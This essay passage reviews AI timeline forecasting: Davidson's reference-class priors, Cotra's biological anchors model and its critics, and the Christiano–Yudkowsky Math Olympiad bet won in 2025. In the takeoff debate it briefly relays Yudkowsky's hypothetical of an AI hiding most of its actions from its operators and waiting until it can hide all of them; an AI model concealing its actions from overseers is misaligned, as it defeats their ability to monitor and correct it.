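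The numerator shrinks each year and the denominator stays at 379. If 2026 ends without AGI, the chance of getting it by 2036 will be 10/379, or 2.6 percent. AI has improved enormously since Davidson wrote, but the model counts only the years without AGI, so its estimate falls slightly with each one. Davidson listed ignoring progress among the weaknesses of his framework, but he thought it made the near-term estimates too high rather than too low, because the AI of 2021 was nowhere near AGI.

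### Four reference classes

The first-trial probability matters more than any other input, and Davidson used reference classes to choose it. The table applies the formula to each class, with 64 failures so far and 16 years remaining.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 at the lowest, 1/300 conservatively, 1/50 optimistically | 0.5%, 4.2% or 12% | Most |
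| High-impact technology that a field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Below 8.9% or 4.2% | Weakly |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least |

For the ambitious technologies, Davidson listed 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years. Because this list leaves out the fields that failed, his conservative estimate gives AI researchers only a 25 percent chance of success in their first century. For transformative technology, he assumed that history contains two examples. The conjectures have the best data, since AI Impacts had counted how long they took to solve, but they are the class least like AGI, and Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building it. Forecasters face this trade-off between good data and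 similarity whenever a case is unusual.

The estimates range from half a percent to 12 percent, so the choice of reference class can change the forecast more than twentyfold. Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and said a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Still, the dispute looks very different from the one over Hanson's growth modes and taw's failed prophecies. Davidson followed Kahneman's advice to consult several classes, and all of them gave estimates that made AGI by 2036 unlikely but far from impossible.

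Davidson's choice of what to count as a "trial" affected his estimate about as much as his choice of reference class. A trial can be a year, or a certain percentage increase in either the total work done by AI researchers or the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Research work and computing power were both growing fast, so counting either one gave many more trials before 2036. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent counting years, 8 percent counting research work and 15 percent counting computing power. He put 30 percent weight on each of these and 10 percent on AGI being impossible, which gave about 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 percent by 2036.

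He set the weights by intuition and said so. Someone who thinks computing power drives AI progress should count computing power and expect AGI sooner. But that view is about how AI works, so it has to come from outside the reference classes.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that the framework treats AI research as a series of separate trials, like buying one lottery ticket a year. In practice, later research builds on earlier work. Davidson tested a version in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. Its early estimates were much lower, but after a few decades they were within a factor of two of the simple version's, because the number of remaining steps is unknown.

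### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra forecast "transformative AI," meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She posted the work on LessWrong in September 2020 as a *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asking people not to spread its graphs around. The report became known as "biological anchors," or Bio Anchors, and the model works roughly like this:

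1. **Compute needed.** Compute means computing power, measured here as the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³. Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020, using several comparisons with biology. The main ones ask how large a neural network would have to be to match a human brain, how many examples it would need to learn from, and what that training would cost. The answer depends on whether the AI has to learn tasks that take seconds, weeks or years. At the high end, Cotra estimated all the computation done by the brains of all animals over evolutionary history. She spread her probability over these anchors and, as Epoch AI notes in its guide to the model, left 10 percent for the possibility that they are all far too low.
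2. **Algorithmic progress.** Researchers find more efficient methods, so the number of operations needed falls over time. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three years.
3. **Hardware price.** Chips improve, so a dollar buys more operations each year.
4. **Spending.** Companies become willing to spend more on a single training run.
5. **Date.** For each year, multiply the spending by the operations a dollar buys. This gives the largest training run anyone could afford. The chance of transformative AI by that year is the share of Cotra's probability that falls on requirements no larger than this.

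Cotra's model gave a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary in the Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors* (2022). Davidson, who worked for the same foundation, gave 20 percent for 2100. They defined their targets differently, but not enough to explain the gap. In Cotra's model, compute can reach a level where AI should work, whereas Davidson's has no such threshold.

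Kokotajlo, commenting on Cotra's announcement, called her report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines. He compared it to using a real climate model rather than extending a graph of past temperatures. He also thought it assumed very little. Someone who believes that AI will run short of data, for example, can still use the model by raising the compute requirement or making it fall more slowly. He wanted everyone to start from her model and change the parts they disagreed with, rather than average her date with one based on economic growth. He would later criticize that kind of mixing in his post on the outside view.

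### "The Trick That Never Works"

Yudkowsky disagreed with the whole approach. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021), subtitled "The Trick That Never Works," is a dialogue in which he argues with imaginary versions of earlier forecasters and then with "OpenPhil," a character who stands for Open Philanthropy. His argument goes like this:

1. The date of AGI depends on three things, which are how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph, and ignorance of either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast.
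2. The brain doesn't supply the missing numbers. It runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when we can supply a computer with 20 watts. We see that this is silly because we know that brains and chips use energy differently. They will use computation differently too, and the comparison seems sensible only because we don't know the details.
3. A biological figure therefore fails his old similarity test and isn't a base rate for AGI.
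4. Knowledge increases, so somebody will find a cheaper method than the one in the forecast. His example is again the Netflix entry with its 107 models, which existed because nobody in 2007 knew how to get better results by training one huge network. Halving the cost every few years doesn't capture changes like that. If it did, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing power that AlphaGo, the program that did it, used.
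5. People have tried this before, and it failed.
6. So forecasters should throw out the estimate completely, without even keeping it as the middle of a wide range, and should not count on more than about two years' warning of AGI.

Yudkowsky's second premise shows that a match in quantity means little by itself. But energy never limited AI the way computing power did, and a commenter made a similar point about the first premise. Over the history of AI, computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and human labor by only a few. The commenter thought a forecast should use all the inputs but give the most weight to the one that had changed most.

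### His own reference class

The fifth premise is an argument from a reference class of past AI forecasts, which is odd in an essay that attacks people for misusing base rates. In 1988 the roboticist Moravec estimated that the brain does 10 trillion operations per second, that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, and that strong AI would follow. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but he was wrong about the AI. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in 2023. Around 2006 someone on the internet calculated that evolution had used about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain, and concluded that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky also includes his own 1999 forecast, made when he was nineteen, that the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to take off was 2020.

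He also cites the writer Charles Platt's rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. OpenPhil's median in the dialogue is 2050, thirty years after the report.

This record is thinner than the title suggests. By December 2021 only Moravec's date and Yudkowsky's own had passed. Kurzweil's was still two years off, and the person with the 10⁴³ operations hadn't yet been wrong about AGI being far away. After two failures in two attempts, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 4 chance, which is poor but doesn't justify the title's "never." Yudkowsky didn't rest his case on the count, though. He wrote that earlier failures justify "defeasible skepticism, but not invincible skepticism," and that they mattered here because Cotra was repeating the same mistake. The record therefore supports his case only if the reader already accepts his causal argument about why the forecasts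 failed. taw's record of failed prophecies had lacked such an argument.

A character called Humbali speaks for the people Yudkowsky thinks misuse the outside view. Humbali calls Moravec's date a base rate and says that anyone unsure of their own model should move toward it. When that date proves wrong, he adopts the next biological figure as his new base rate. Later he argues that Yudkowsky, who expects AGI before 2050, should push his estimate back simply because he might be wrong. Humbali's reasoning is that being less sure means spreading the probability more widely.

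Yudkowsky answers with an extreme case, in which somebody reasons that humans have gone about 50,000 years without building AGI and will probably take about as long again. That distribution is very wide, but it implies about 99 percent confidence that AGI won't come in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident. So uncertainty doesn't push a forecast in any particular direction until you have decided which distribution represents total ignorance. This is a sound reply to Humbali, and it also applies to Davidson, whose estimate depends heavily on a low starting probability. Davidson would accept that, since he has said that any estimate for 2036 much below 5 percent comes from the starting assumption and not from the years of failure.

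Yudkowsky had said both that the biological estimate gives us no information and that it is predictably too late. He had OpenPhil object that if it gives none, we can't know which way it's wrong. He partly granted this, and revised his position to say that the method gives very little information and that, separately, his own model makes Cotra's dates look too late. He didn't give a date, because he considered naming years harmful and feared that any number he stated would be worse than his intuition.

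### A bound, not a date

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy and had argued with Yudkowsky about tool AI in 2012, replied to him within weeks in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He called Cotra's model the biggest input to his thinking about timelines, apart from trust in other people's judgment. He thought most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions her report explicitly doesn't make, in particular that developers will build transformative AI with 2020 methods.

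In his companion essay *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky says he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful. If you can walk to a town in five hours, you'll probably be there within five hours, and a lift would only get you there sooner. Similarly, if enough brute-force training would produce transformative AI, then the date when people can afford that training is a rough latest date, and a cheaper method would only bring AGI forward.

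Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument and replied that scaling up existing designs might not lead to AGI. He suspected that if developers scaled up GPT-3's design to the size Cotra calculated, it would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. The disagreement depended mainly on this claim, which people could test. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but developers also added new ways of training models to reason, so nobody has run exactly the experiment he described. As far as anyone can tell, scaling keeps improving models well past the point he expected.

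Cotra's personal median was 2050, close to the model's 2052, which weakens this defense. She was using the model's date as an estimate and not only as a latest date, as were readers who treated 2052 as the expected year.

Yudkowsky (2025) went further in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He said he believed that Open Philanthropy and much of the effective altruism movement had held bad AI timelines, reached them by invalid reasoning, and let them control funding. He invited people to refute him. One commenter asked whether he objected to anyone producing a timelines model or only to Open Philanthropy relying on it. The distinction matters because a model can improve a debate and still be a poor basis for deciding how urgently to spend money.

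### How fast the inputs grew

Davidson published a new version of the model in 2023 that accounted for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared its assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses Crox's comparison to check Cotra's assumptions as well.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured, 2020 to 2025 |
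|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of the algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Both together | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 is the assumed total divided by the assumed algorithmic progress. Cotra's estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, and together they predicted much of the boom in data centers. She didn't account for companies running each training job for longer, but about three quarters of the error, on a log scale, comes from algorithmic progress.

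Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and the model's typical requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude. By a rough calculation, growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in 22 years, by 2042, and growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in 12, by 2032. Crox's full recalculation of Davidson's version with Epoch AI's numbers gives 2030.

Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They took the best image-recognition programs of 2012 to 2019, six in all, and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program. The amount halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers improve quickly on a narrow test with a clear score, and nobody could aim directly at transformative AI when nobody had built it. She said that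 she had done very little research on this input and that many readers would want to change it.

Later work found that the apparent pace of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold depending on the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy savings on AlexNet's task, while frontier systems still had plenty of room to improve. Even without Cotra's adjustment, 1.7 times a year is far below 3.0. Her causal model went wrong mostly because its input for how fast algorithms improve was a base rate from the wrong reference class, one that wasn't much like the case she cared about.

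### Cotra's later forecasts

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. Since then she has also made one-year forecasts, which people can check against results. In December 2024 she predicted AI's progress in 2025, and she was somewhat too optimistic about most benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She expected the leading companies' combined annualized revenue to reach about $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion.

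She underestimated AI abilities in her forecasts for 2026. By then she worked at METR, which evaluates AI models and measures the length of software task that an AI can complete about half the time, timed by how long a human expert would need. In January the record was about five hours. She predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with 80 percent confidence that it would be under about 40. In February a new model reached about 12 hours. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that she now expected more than 100 hours.

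In the footnotes she extended the trend to December in three ways. The record had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which implied about 16 hours. It had doubled about every four months since 2024, which implied 43, and every three and a half months in 2025 alone, which implied 54. Her own forecast had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, adjusted upward a little, and she concluded that she would have done better to use only the previous year. The three figures differ only in how much of the same graph they use, so even a forecaster with clean, regular data has to choose a reference class. The best choice in this case was the shortest period, which also had the fewest data points.

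She also predicted that the top score on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks would rise from 154 to 169 during 2026, about the same pace as before. In August she reviewed ten predictions about particular tasks, with two AI models helping to score them, and judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, but AI was not close to organizing a wedding without human help.

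In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, she still saw a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will be as different from ours as ours is from that of hunter-gatherers. She gave a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026, and wrote in March that for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled it out.

### The method or the numbers?

Cotra's forecast was wrong mostly in its numbers, and its structure held up well. AI did improve mainly because companies trained bigger models, and improvements in algorithms could be measured as a multiplier on compute, which Yudkowsky had doubted. No new method has yet replaced large neural networks. Alexander, who had been skeptical in 2022, concluded that with correct growth rates the forecast would have looked prescient six years later.

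Cotra's forecast went wrong on the rate at which knowledge improves, which Yudkowsky had said nobody could graph. He was also right about the direction of the error. He expected AGI before 2050 because researchers would either succeed with the current approach or find a better one, and so far the current approach has worked faster than Cotra assumed. But his advice to throw the model away would have discarded the part that worked. Other people could find and fix the error in her forecast because she had written down each assumption separately, which they could not do for the median Yudkowsky refused to state.

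Part of the method does look bad. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays reader David Schneider-Joseph's objection that she based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons provide almost no information about AI in 2020, and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. At her own rate of progress, algorithms improve about 250-fold in twenty years, so a forecaster using the same method in 2000 would have concluded that the AI methods of 2020 would be about as good as the brain. Cotra thought they were hundreds of times worse. Yudkowsky's complaint about biology seems right here, and better data on growth rates wouldn't fix this flaw.

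The model's forecast was also overconfident. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, pointed out that the model used single values for the fall in hardware prices and for algorithmic progress when it should have used ranges. A forecaster who used a range such as "between 1.3 and 3 times a year" would have found that the date depended heavily on this input and assigned much more than 10 percent probability to the years before 2031.

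The corrected date of 2030 also doesn't show that the repaired model works, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. Many forecasters now expect a similar date, but some of them built on Cotra's model, so their agreement isn't fully independent evidence. If AGI arrives before 2036, that won't settle whether Davidson's 8 percent estimate was wrong either. It will favor a forecaster who said 32 percent by a factor of only about four, and people will still disagree about whether Davidson chose the wrong reference classes or an unlikely event happened.

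## Christiano, Yudkowsky and the Math Olympiad bet, 2021 to 2025

Yudkowsky refused to put a date on AGI when he attacked biological anchors, but that same autumn he did put a number on a smaller question, in a bet with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano also wrote on LessWrong, and years earlier he had left theoretical work he loved for practical machine learning because he expected neural networks to matter most. Both men feared that AI might destroy humanity, but they disagreed about takeoff. Christiano expected enormous investment and smooth progress that trends could track, while Yudkowsky expected jumps that trends would miss.

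Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* begins with the Hanson debate of 2008, and much of the 2021 argument sounds like a sequel to it. But Hanson had doubted that anyone would program a human-level AI for a very long time, while Christiano thought the neural networks of 2021 were already an early version of one. Yudkowsky put Christiano in a "more clueful class" than the people who had agreed with Hanson. He also thought that arguing with Hanson had made his own forecasts much too conservative.

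Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in a group chat from September to November 2021. Cotra, Karnofsky, Ngo and others joined in, and Yudkowsky's institute published the transcripts.

### Smooth progress and the Wright Flyer

In a 2018 essay, Christiano defined slow takeoff as the world economy doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, several times faster than today. Even "slow" takeoff is therefore a dramatic forecast, in which AI upends the economy before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until, without warning, "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds."

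Christiano's basic argument runs like this:

1. Before developers build an incredibly intelligent AI, they will build one that is slightly worse.
2. The slightly worse AI will already change the world almost as much.
3. So growth will have sped up enormously by the time the incredibly intelligent AI arrives.

Yudkowsky thought the first step was always true in some sense, and he attacked the second. He argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights needn't have 95 percent of the ability. AlphaGo, he said, contained only a little innovation compared with earlier programs, yet it broke the trend in computer Go. Effects can also depend on thresholds. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it does from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. And an AI that can redesign itself might pass through the intermediate stages too quickly for anyone to build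 a business on them.

Yudkowsky's main historical example was human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly all of our brain machinery, but they didn't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, whereas companies will be working hard to make AI useful. He argued that abilities tend to improve gradually when people are trying to improve them, but can change very fast when nobody is. Yudkowsky thought this missed the lesson of evolution, that a small change to a brain can produce a huge range of abilities at once.

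They also read the history of flight differently. "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly," Yudkowsky wrote, and he doubted that anyone could have predicted the date by studying earlier vehicles. Cotra replied on Christiano's behalf that the Flyer didn't transform travel in 1903, and that the airline industry came only after years of investment. She argued for tracking a quantity that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of a mile traveled.

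Christiano reduced his view to two general claims. Big jumps are rare when many people work on a problem and make steady progress, and many people will work on a problem when it is worth a lot of money. He offered these as tendencies and said that a major AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge them.

### Ten jumps in 37 trends

The strongest evidence for the claim that jumps are rare comes from AI Impacts, the group Kokotajlo had worked for. In a study finished in 2020, its researchers compiled the history of 37 technological trends, including ship size, bridge length, explosive power and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each new record, they calculated how many years the old trend would have needed to reach it, and they called the jump large if the answer was more than 100 years.

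They found ten large jumps that stood up to checking, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten were:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of buildings
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, in the size of ships
- the Atlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, in the speed of messages
- the Paris Gun of the First World War, in the altitude that anything man-made had reached
- the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in the speed of travel
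- the George Washington Bridge, in the length of suspension bridges
- the atomic bomb, in the power of explosives
- the intercontinental missile, in the speed of delivering a weapon
- a superconductor found in 1987, in the temperature at which superconductors work

That is about one large jump for every four trends, although many of the trends cover a century or more. If anything, the rate is too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose many of the trends after somebody suggested that they might contain a jump. This is a far better reference class than taw's failed prophecies, because the researchers defined a jump, listed the cases and counted the trends that had none.

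Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned whether trends in ships and bridges are relevant to AI. He said that either there is an undiscovered algorithm that can do science at a human level without enormous computing power or there isn't, and he couldn't see why the size of steamships should affect anyone's opinion on that. Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely agreed with Christiano, answered that the trends show how often human ideas bring large jumps rather than small gains. He argued that when thousands of people search for improvements, their many small discoveries average out into steady progress, and that this has held for computer science too. In his view, someone who expects a giant algorithmic leap just as AI starts to speed up its own development is predicting a "separate, additional miracle."

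Yudkowsky didn't think bridges or atomic weapons had anything to do with AI. He compared Christiano and Shulman to observers at the dawn of humanity trying to forecast civilization from how often earlier adaptations had helped a species in many environments at once. He expected most readers to take away "plain old Robin-Hanson-style reference class tennis." Cotra objected that the only similarity the study assumes between bridges and AI is that people try hard to improve both.

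A LessWrong commenter pointed out that the predictions of Christiano's theory depend on where you draw the boundary of a field. When the Wright brothers started, few people were working on powered airplanes, but if you count balloons and airships, flight was a crowded field. After any jump, a defender of the theory could therefore say that the winning approach had been uncrowded. Christiano replied that he was talking about goals that people care about, however broadly you describe them. He added that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in a big field investors notice it well before it pulls ahead.

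That is a fair defense, and some of the ten jumps fit it. Telegraph lines had worked on land for years before anyone laid one across the Atlantic, so the technology didn't surprise people even though the graph jumped. But the commenter's objection is another form of the reference class problem, which matters most for a technology like AI that people pursue in many different ways.

Christiano gave about a 30 percent chance to a fast takeoff, in which the economy doubles in one year without first doubling over four years. He said he had chosen that definition to be more abrupt than any historical precedent, but a reader checked estimates of world output and found two similar accelerations around the beginning of farming. Christiano conceded the point, though he was skeptical of such old numbers and suspected that later revisions would make those jumps smaller.

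### Looking for something to bet on

Each man thought his own view fit the evidence so far, and Christiano was tired of hearing afterward that events had supported Yudkowsky. He wanted predictions on the record so that they could have a better discussion in five years. He offered to bet on almost anything Yudkowsky chose, preferably in AI.

In early November, Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample to Christiano's view. A new program, EfficientZero, had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, while DeepMind had trained its program MuZero on 200 million. That looked like an improvement of up to 2,000 times, and Yudkowsky said that, if true, it was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view. But the programs hadn't reached the same level of play, and the writer Gwern Branwen estimated the real gain at about four times. Christiano guessed that the two previous years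 had brought fourfold and twofold gains, so another fourfold gain was nothing special. DeepMind then published a similar result.

Yudkowsky conceded a "Bayes point" to Christiano, meaning a small gain in credibility for whoever had given the higher probability to what happened. He added that he would expect this even if his own view was right. If progress comes in jumps, most weeks are still quiet, so Christiano would collect small wins nearly all the time, and Yudkowsky would win them back all at once every year or two.

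This made it hard to find a bet. Cotra suggested betting on how many of a basket of AI benchmarks would break upward from their trends in two or three years. Yudkowsky was reluctant because he too would expect a steady trend to continue, at least for the next step, and he suspected that he and Christiano would look at the same graph and agree. He said he would be more interested in cases where Christiano disagreed with superforecasters. He also mused about putting his $6,000 retirement account into whatever Christiano and Shulman recommended, to see whether their way of thinking produced results.

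Yudkowsky proposed three outcomes that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right: the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the end of the world, ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, and a single AI model costing $10 trillion to train. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers, and he thought $10 trillion training runs would come only after humanity had faced the main danger from AI. He offered to bet on milder versions, such as $1 billion training runs, and on economic growth. But a bet on growth was awkward to settle, because Yudkowsky could hardly win it until the world was about to end.

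They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make bold predictions too, but found none that would resolve in time. He saw the future as mostly unpredictable, and often could say only that an event wouldn't surprise him. When they discussed machine translation, he thought a model the size of GPT-3 must already understand language well enough to translate like a native speaker, if someone found the right way to train it. He wouldn't say when that would happen. Christiano described the boring version of machine translation he expected by 2024 and estimated its quality and price.

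Theorem proving was the exception. Yudkowsky thought he might be more optimistic about it than Christiano and asked what theorem provers shouldn't be able to do within five years. Christiano named the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is an annual contest in which the best pre-university students write full proofs for six problems over two days. Christiano, who had competed in 2008, said the challenge was "significantly more than 5 years away."

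### Eight percent against sixteen

Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if AI solved several theorem-proving problems in 2023 and succeeded at the Math Olympiad in 2024. Christiano put the chance of that at about 1 percent, soon raised it to 2 percent, and put the chance of success by the end of 2025 at less than 4 percent. Someone mentioned that Metaculus users put the chance at about 8 percent, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky replied, "Ha! Okay then," and said his own probability was at least 16 percent.

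Christiano then went through the ten most recent contests and imagined how a very impressive theorem prover would do on each. The medal looked out of reach in four, tough but possible in four, and imaginable in two. He had forgotten how often four solved problems out of six are enough for gold. An AI would also get several attempts and need only one lucky year. He felt bad about his 4 percent and raised his probability of a gold medal to 8 percent, but kept 4 percent for an AI solving the hardest problem of any contest from 2022 to 2025.

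Each man's method was unexpected given his reputation. Christiano believed in trends, but he reached his number by reading old exam papers and thinking about which problems a machine could solve. Yudkowsky took a crowd's forecast and doubled it, despite his distrust of reference classes for AI. He had no detailed account of how an AI would win the medal, only a sense that existing methods were missing a key idea that someone might find. Superforecasters who considered the same question the following year gave even lower odds than Christiano.

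In February 2022, Christiano set out the terms in a LessWrong post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He put his own probability below 8 percent and Yudkowsky's above 16 percent that an AI built before the contest would win gold under the contest's time limits. They would keep score in bits rather than money. Bits measure how strongly an outcome favors one forecaster over another, and are calculated as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two gave to what happened.

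| | An AI wins gold | No AI wins gold |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's probability | 8% | 92% |
| Yudkowsky's probability | 16% | 84% |
| Ratio | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |
| Score | 1 bit to Yudkowsky | 0.13 bits to Christiano |

Christiano would have to win nearly eight bets like this to make up for losing one. The scoring is still fair, because both men thought he would probably win. The imbalance also fits what Yudkowsky had said about small, steady wins on one side and rare, large ones on the other.

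Christiano urged Yudkowsky to state a higher number if he believed one, since he would get more credit. Yudkowsky would have gained 1.9 bits at 30 percent. He didn't raise his forecast, and after emailing him, Christiano treated it as exactly 16 percent. Yudkowsky never gave a figure for the hardest problem, so there was no rival forecast to score Christiano's 4 percent against.

Readers' comments were less favorable to Christiano. One guessed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16 percent, and another gave 30 percent on intuition. Christiano said this made him uneasy, and that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian position. A former juror for a similar contest thought that a program could already solve most geometry problems by brute-force algebra, and that in a year like 2015 a specialized system might score 35 points without any general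 ability.

Another reader thought doubling anyone's credibility over a single event that neither man had studied closely was absurd, and suggested a change of about 5 percent. Christiano largely agreed, because the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people wanted to know whose model of AI was right. He moved the sentence about doubling to a footnote.

### Silver, then gold

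The first serious challenge came in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal (Google DeepMind, 2025). People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, far longer than the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours.

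AlphaProof solved problem 6, which usually counted as the hardest problem under Christiano's rule. But if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, problem 3 counted instead, because Christiano expected combinatorics to be harder for machines. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof solved neither problem 3 nor that year's other combinatorics problem, so he was right that combinatorics would be harder for machines.

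People could already trade on the bet through the prediction market Manifold, under the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The price rose to 69 percent after the silver medal, but had fallen to 45 percent when Christiano posted there before the 2025 contest to explain how he would settle the bet. He would give no partial credit for unfinished proofs. A company couldn't make a hundred separate attempts and report the best, but a system could try many approaches at once if it chose its own answer. Some people thought a solution found later in 2025 should also count, since Yudkowsky had once referred to "the end of 2025." Christiano said he would have given about 10 percent to that version.

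OpenAI announced its result on July 19, 2025. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the announcement by the researcher Alexander Wei. An experimental language model solved five of the six problems under the students' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medalists graded each proof and had to agree on its score, and the total was 35 points.

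Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, also for solving five problems. Only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score and called its solutions "astonishing in many respects" in a statement quoted in the LessWrong post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Google's model worked within the time limit and, as Willison notes, didn't use tools either. Both companies' models scored exactly the 35 points required for gold.

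The Manifold price jumped to 93 percent after OpenAI's announcement. Christiano then confirmed that the condition was met, the market resolved to yes, and Yudkowsky won his bit. Yudkowsky had given the event only a 16 percent chance, so he was less surprised than Christiano but hadn't expected it. One LessWrong commenter did better than either of them, having bet $500 at even odds in early 2023 that an AI would win gold by 2026. The commenter's causal model was that language models were good enough to suggest promising steps in a proof, and that a program could learn from its own attempts much as DeepMind's Go programs had. That describes AlphaProof's 2024 silver medal quite well, although the systems that won gold wrote their proofs in plain language.

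Both companies' models failed on problem 6, a combinatorics problem. Christiano's 4 percent forecast had therefore survived all four contests.

### The updates he had promised

In his 2022 post, Christiano had also said how a gold medal would change his mind. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to about 40 percent, and his probability of hard takeoff from 30 percent to about 50 percent. He would also give some weight to Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, since he had thought his own picture was clear enough to rule the medal out. The first update doubles the odds and the second multiplies them by about 2.3, so both are close to the one bit he had promised Yudkowsky.

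According to the same post, the bet would be a poor test of trend extrapolation, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. It would also be a poor test of whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving. And the field mattered too little to the economy to test whether investors pour money into valuable technology before it takes off. Christiano called the bet "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in.

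The loss doesn't damage Christiano's two general claims much. His theory always allowed for surprises in neglected areas, and mathematics became less neglected as the leading companies worked to improve their models' reasoning. The update on hard takeoff is harder to judge. Christiano had thought a gold medal would be evidence that takeoff depends on engineering effort and on what people decide to work on, rather than on gradually making models bigger. OpenAI's result surprised many of its own researchers. The company credited both new general-purpose training techniques and much more computation while the model was thinking. Yudkowsky could cite the new techniques in support of his view, and Christiano could cite the growing use of computing power.

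Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained that he had made the common mistake of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in his own area. Yudkowsky had also chosen the topic where they disagreed most, which made it more likely that Christiano's estimate there was unusually bad. Public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what Christiano had expected, so it was fast but within his range. He had mostly worried that a traditional theorem prover would get lucky in a year when 28 points were enough for gold, but general language models won gold with 35 points.

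### An easy exam with one brutal problem

Two weeks after the announcements, Epoch AI argued in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the medal itself had taught people little. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who scores problems from 5 (very easy by Olympiad standards) to 50 ("brutal").

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | The AI systems' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
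| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Correct, with paragraphs of algebra where a person sees the answer in a picture |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Correct, by grinding through the calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Correct, by the standard route |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Correct, by the standard route |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Correct, by the standard route |
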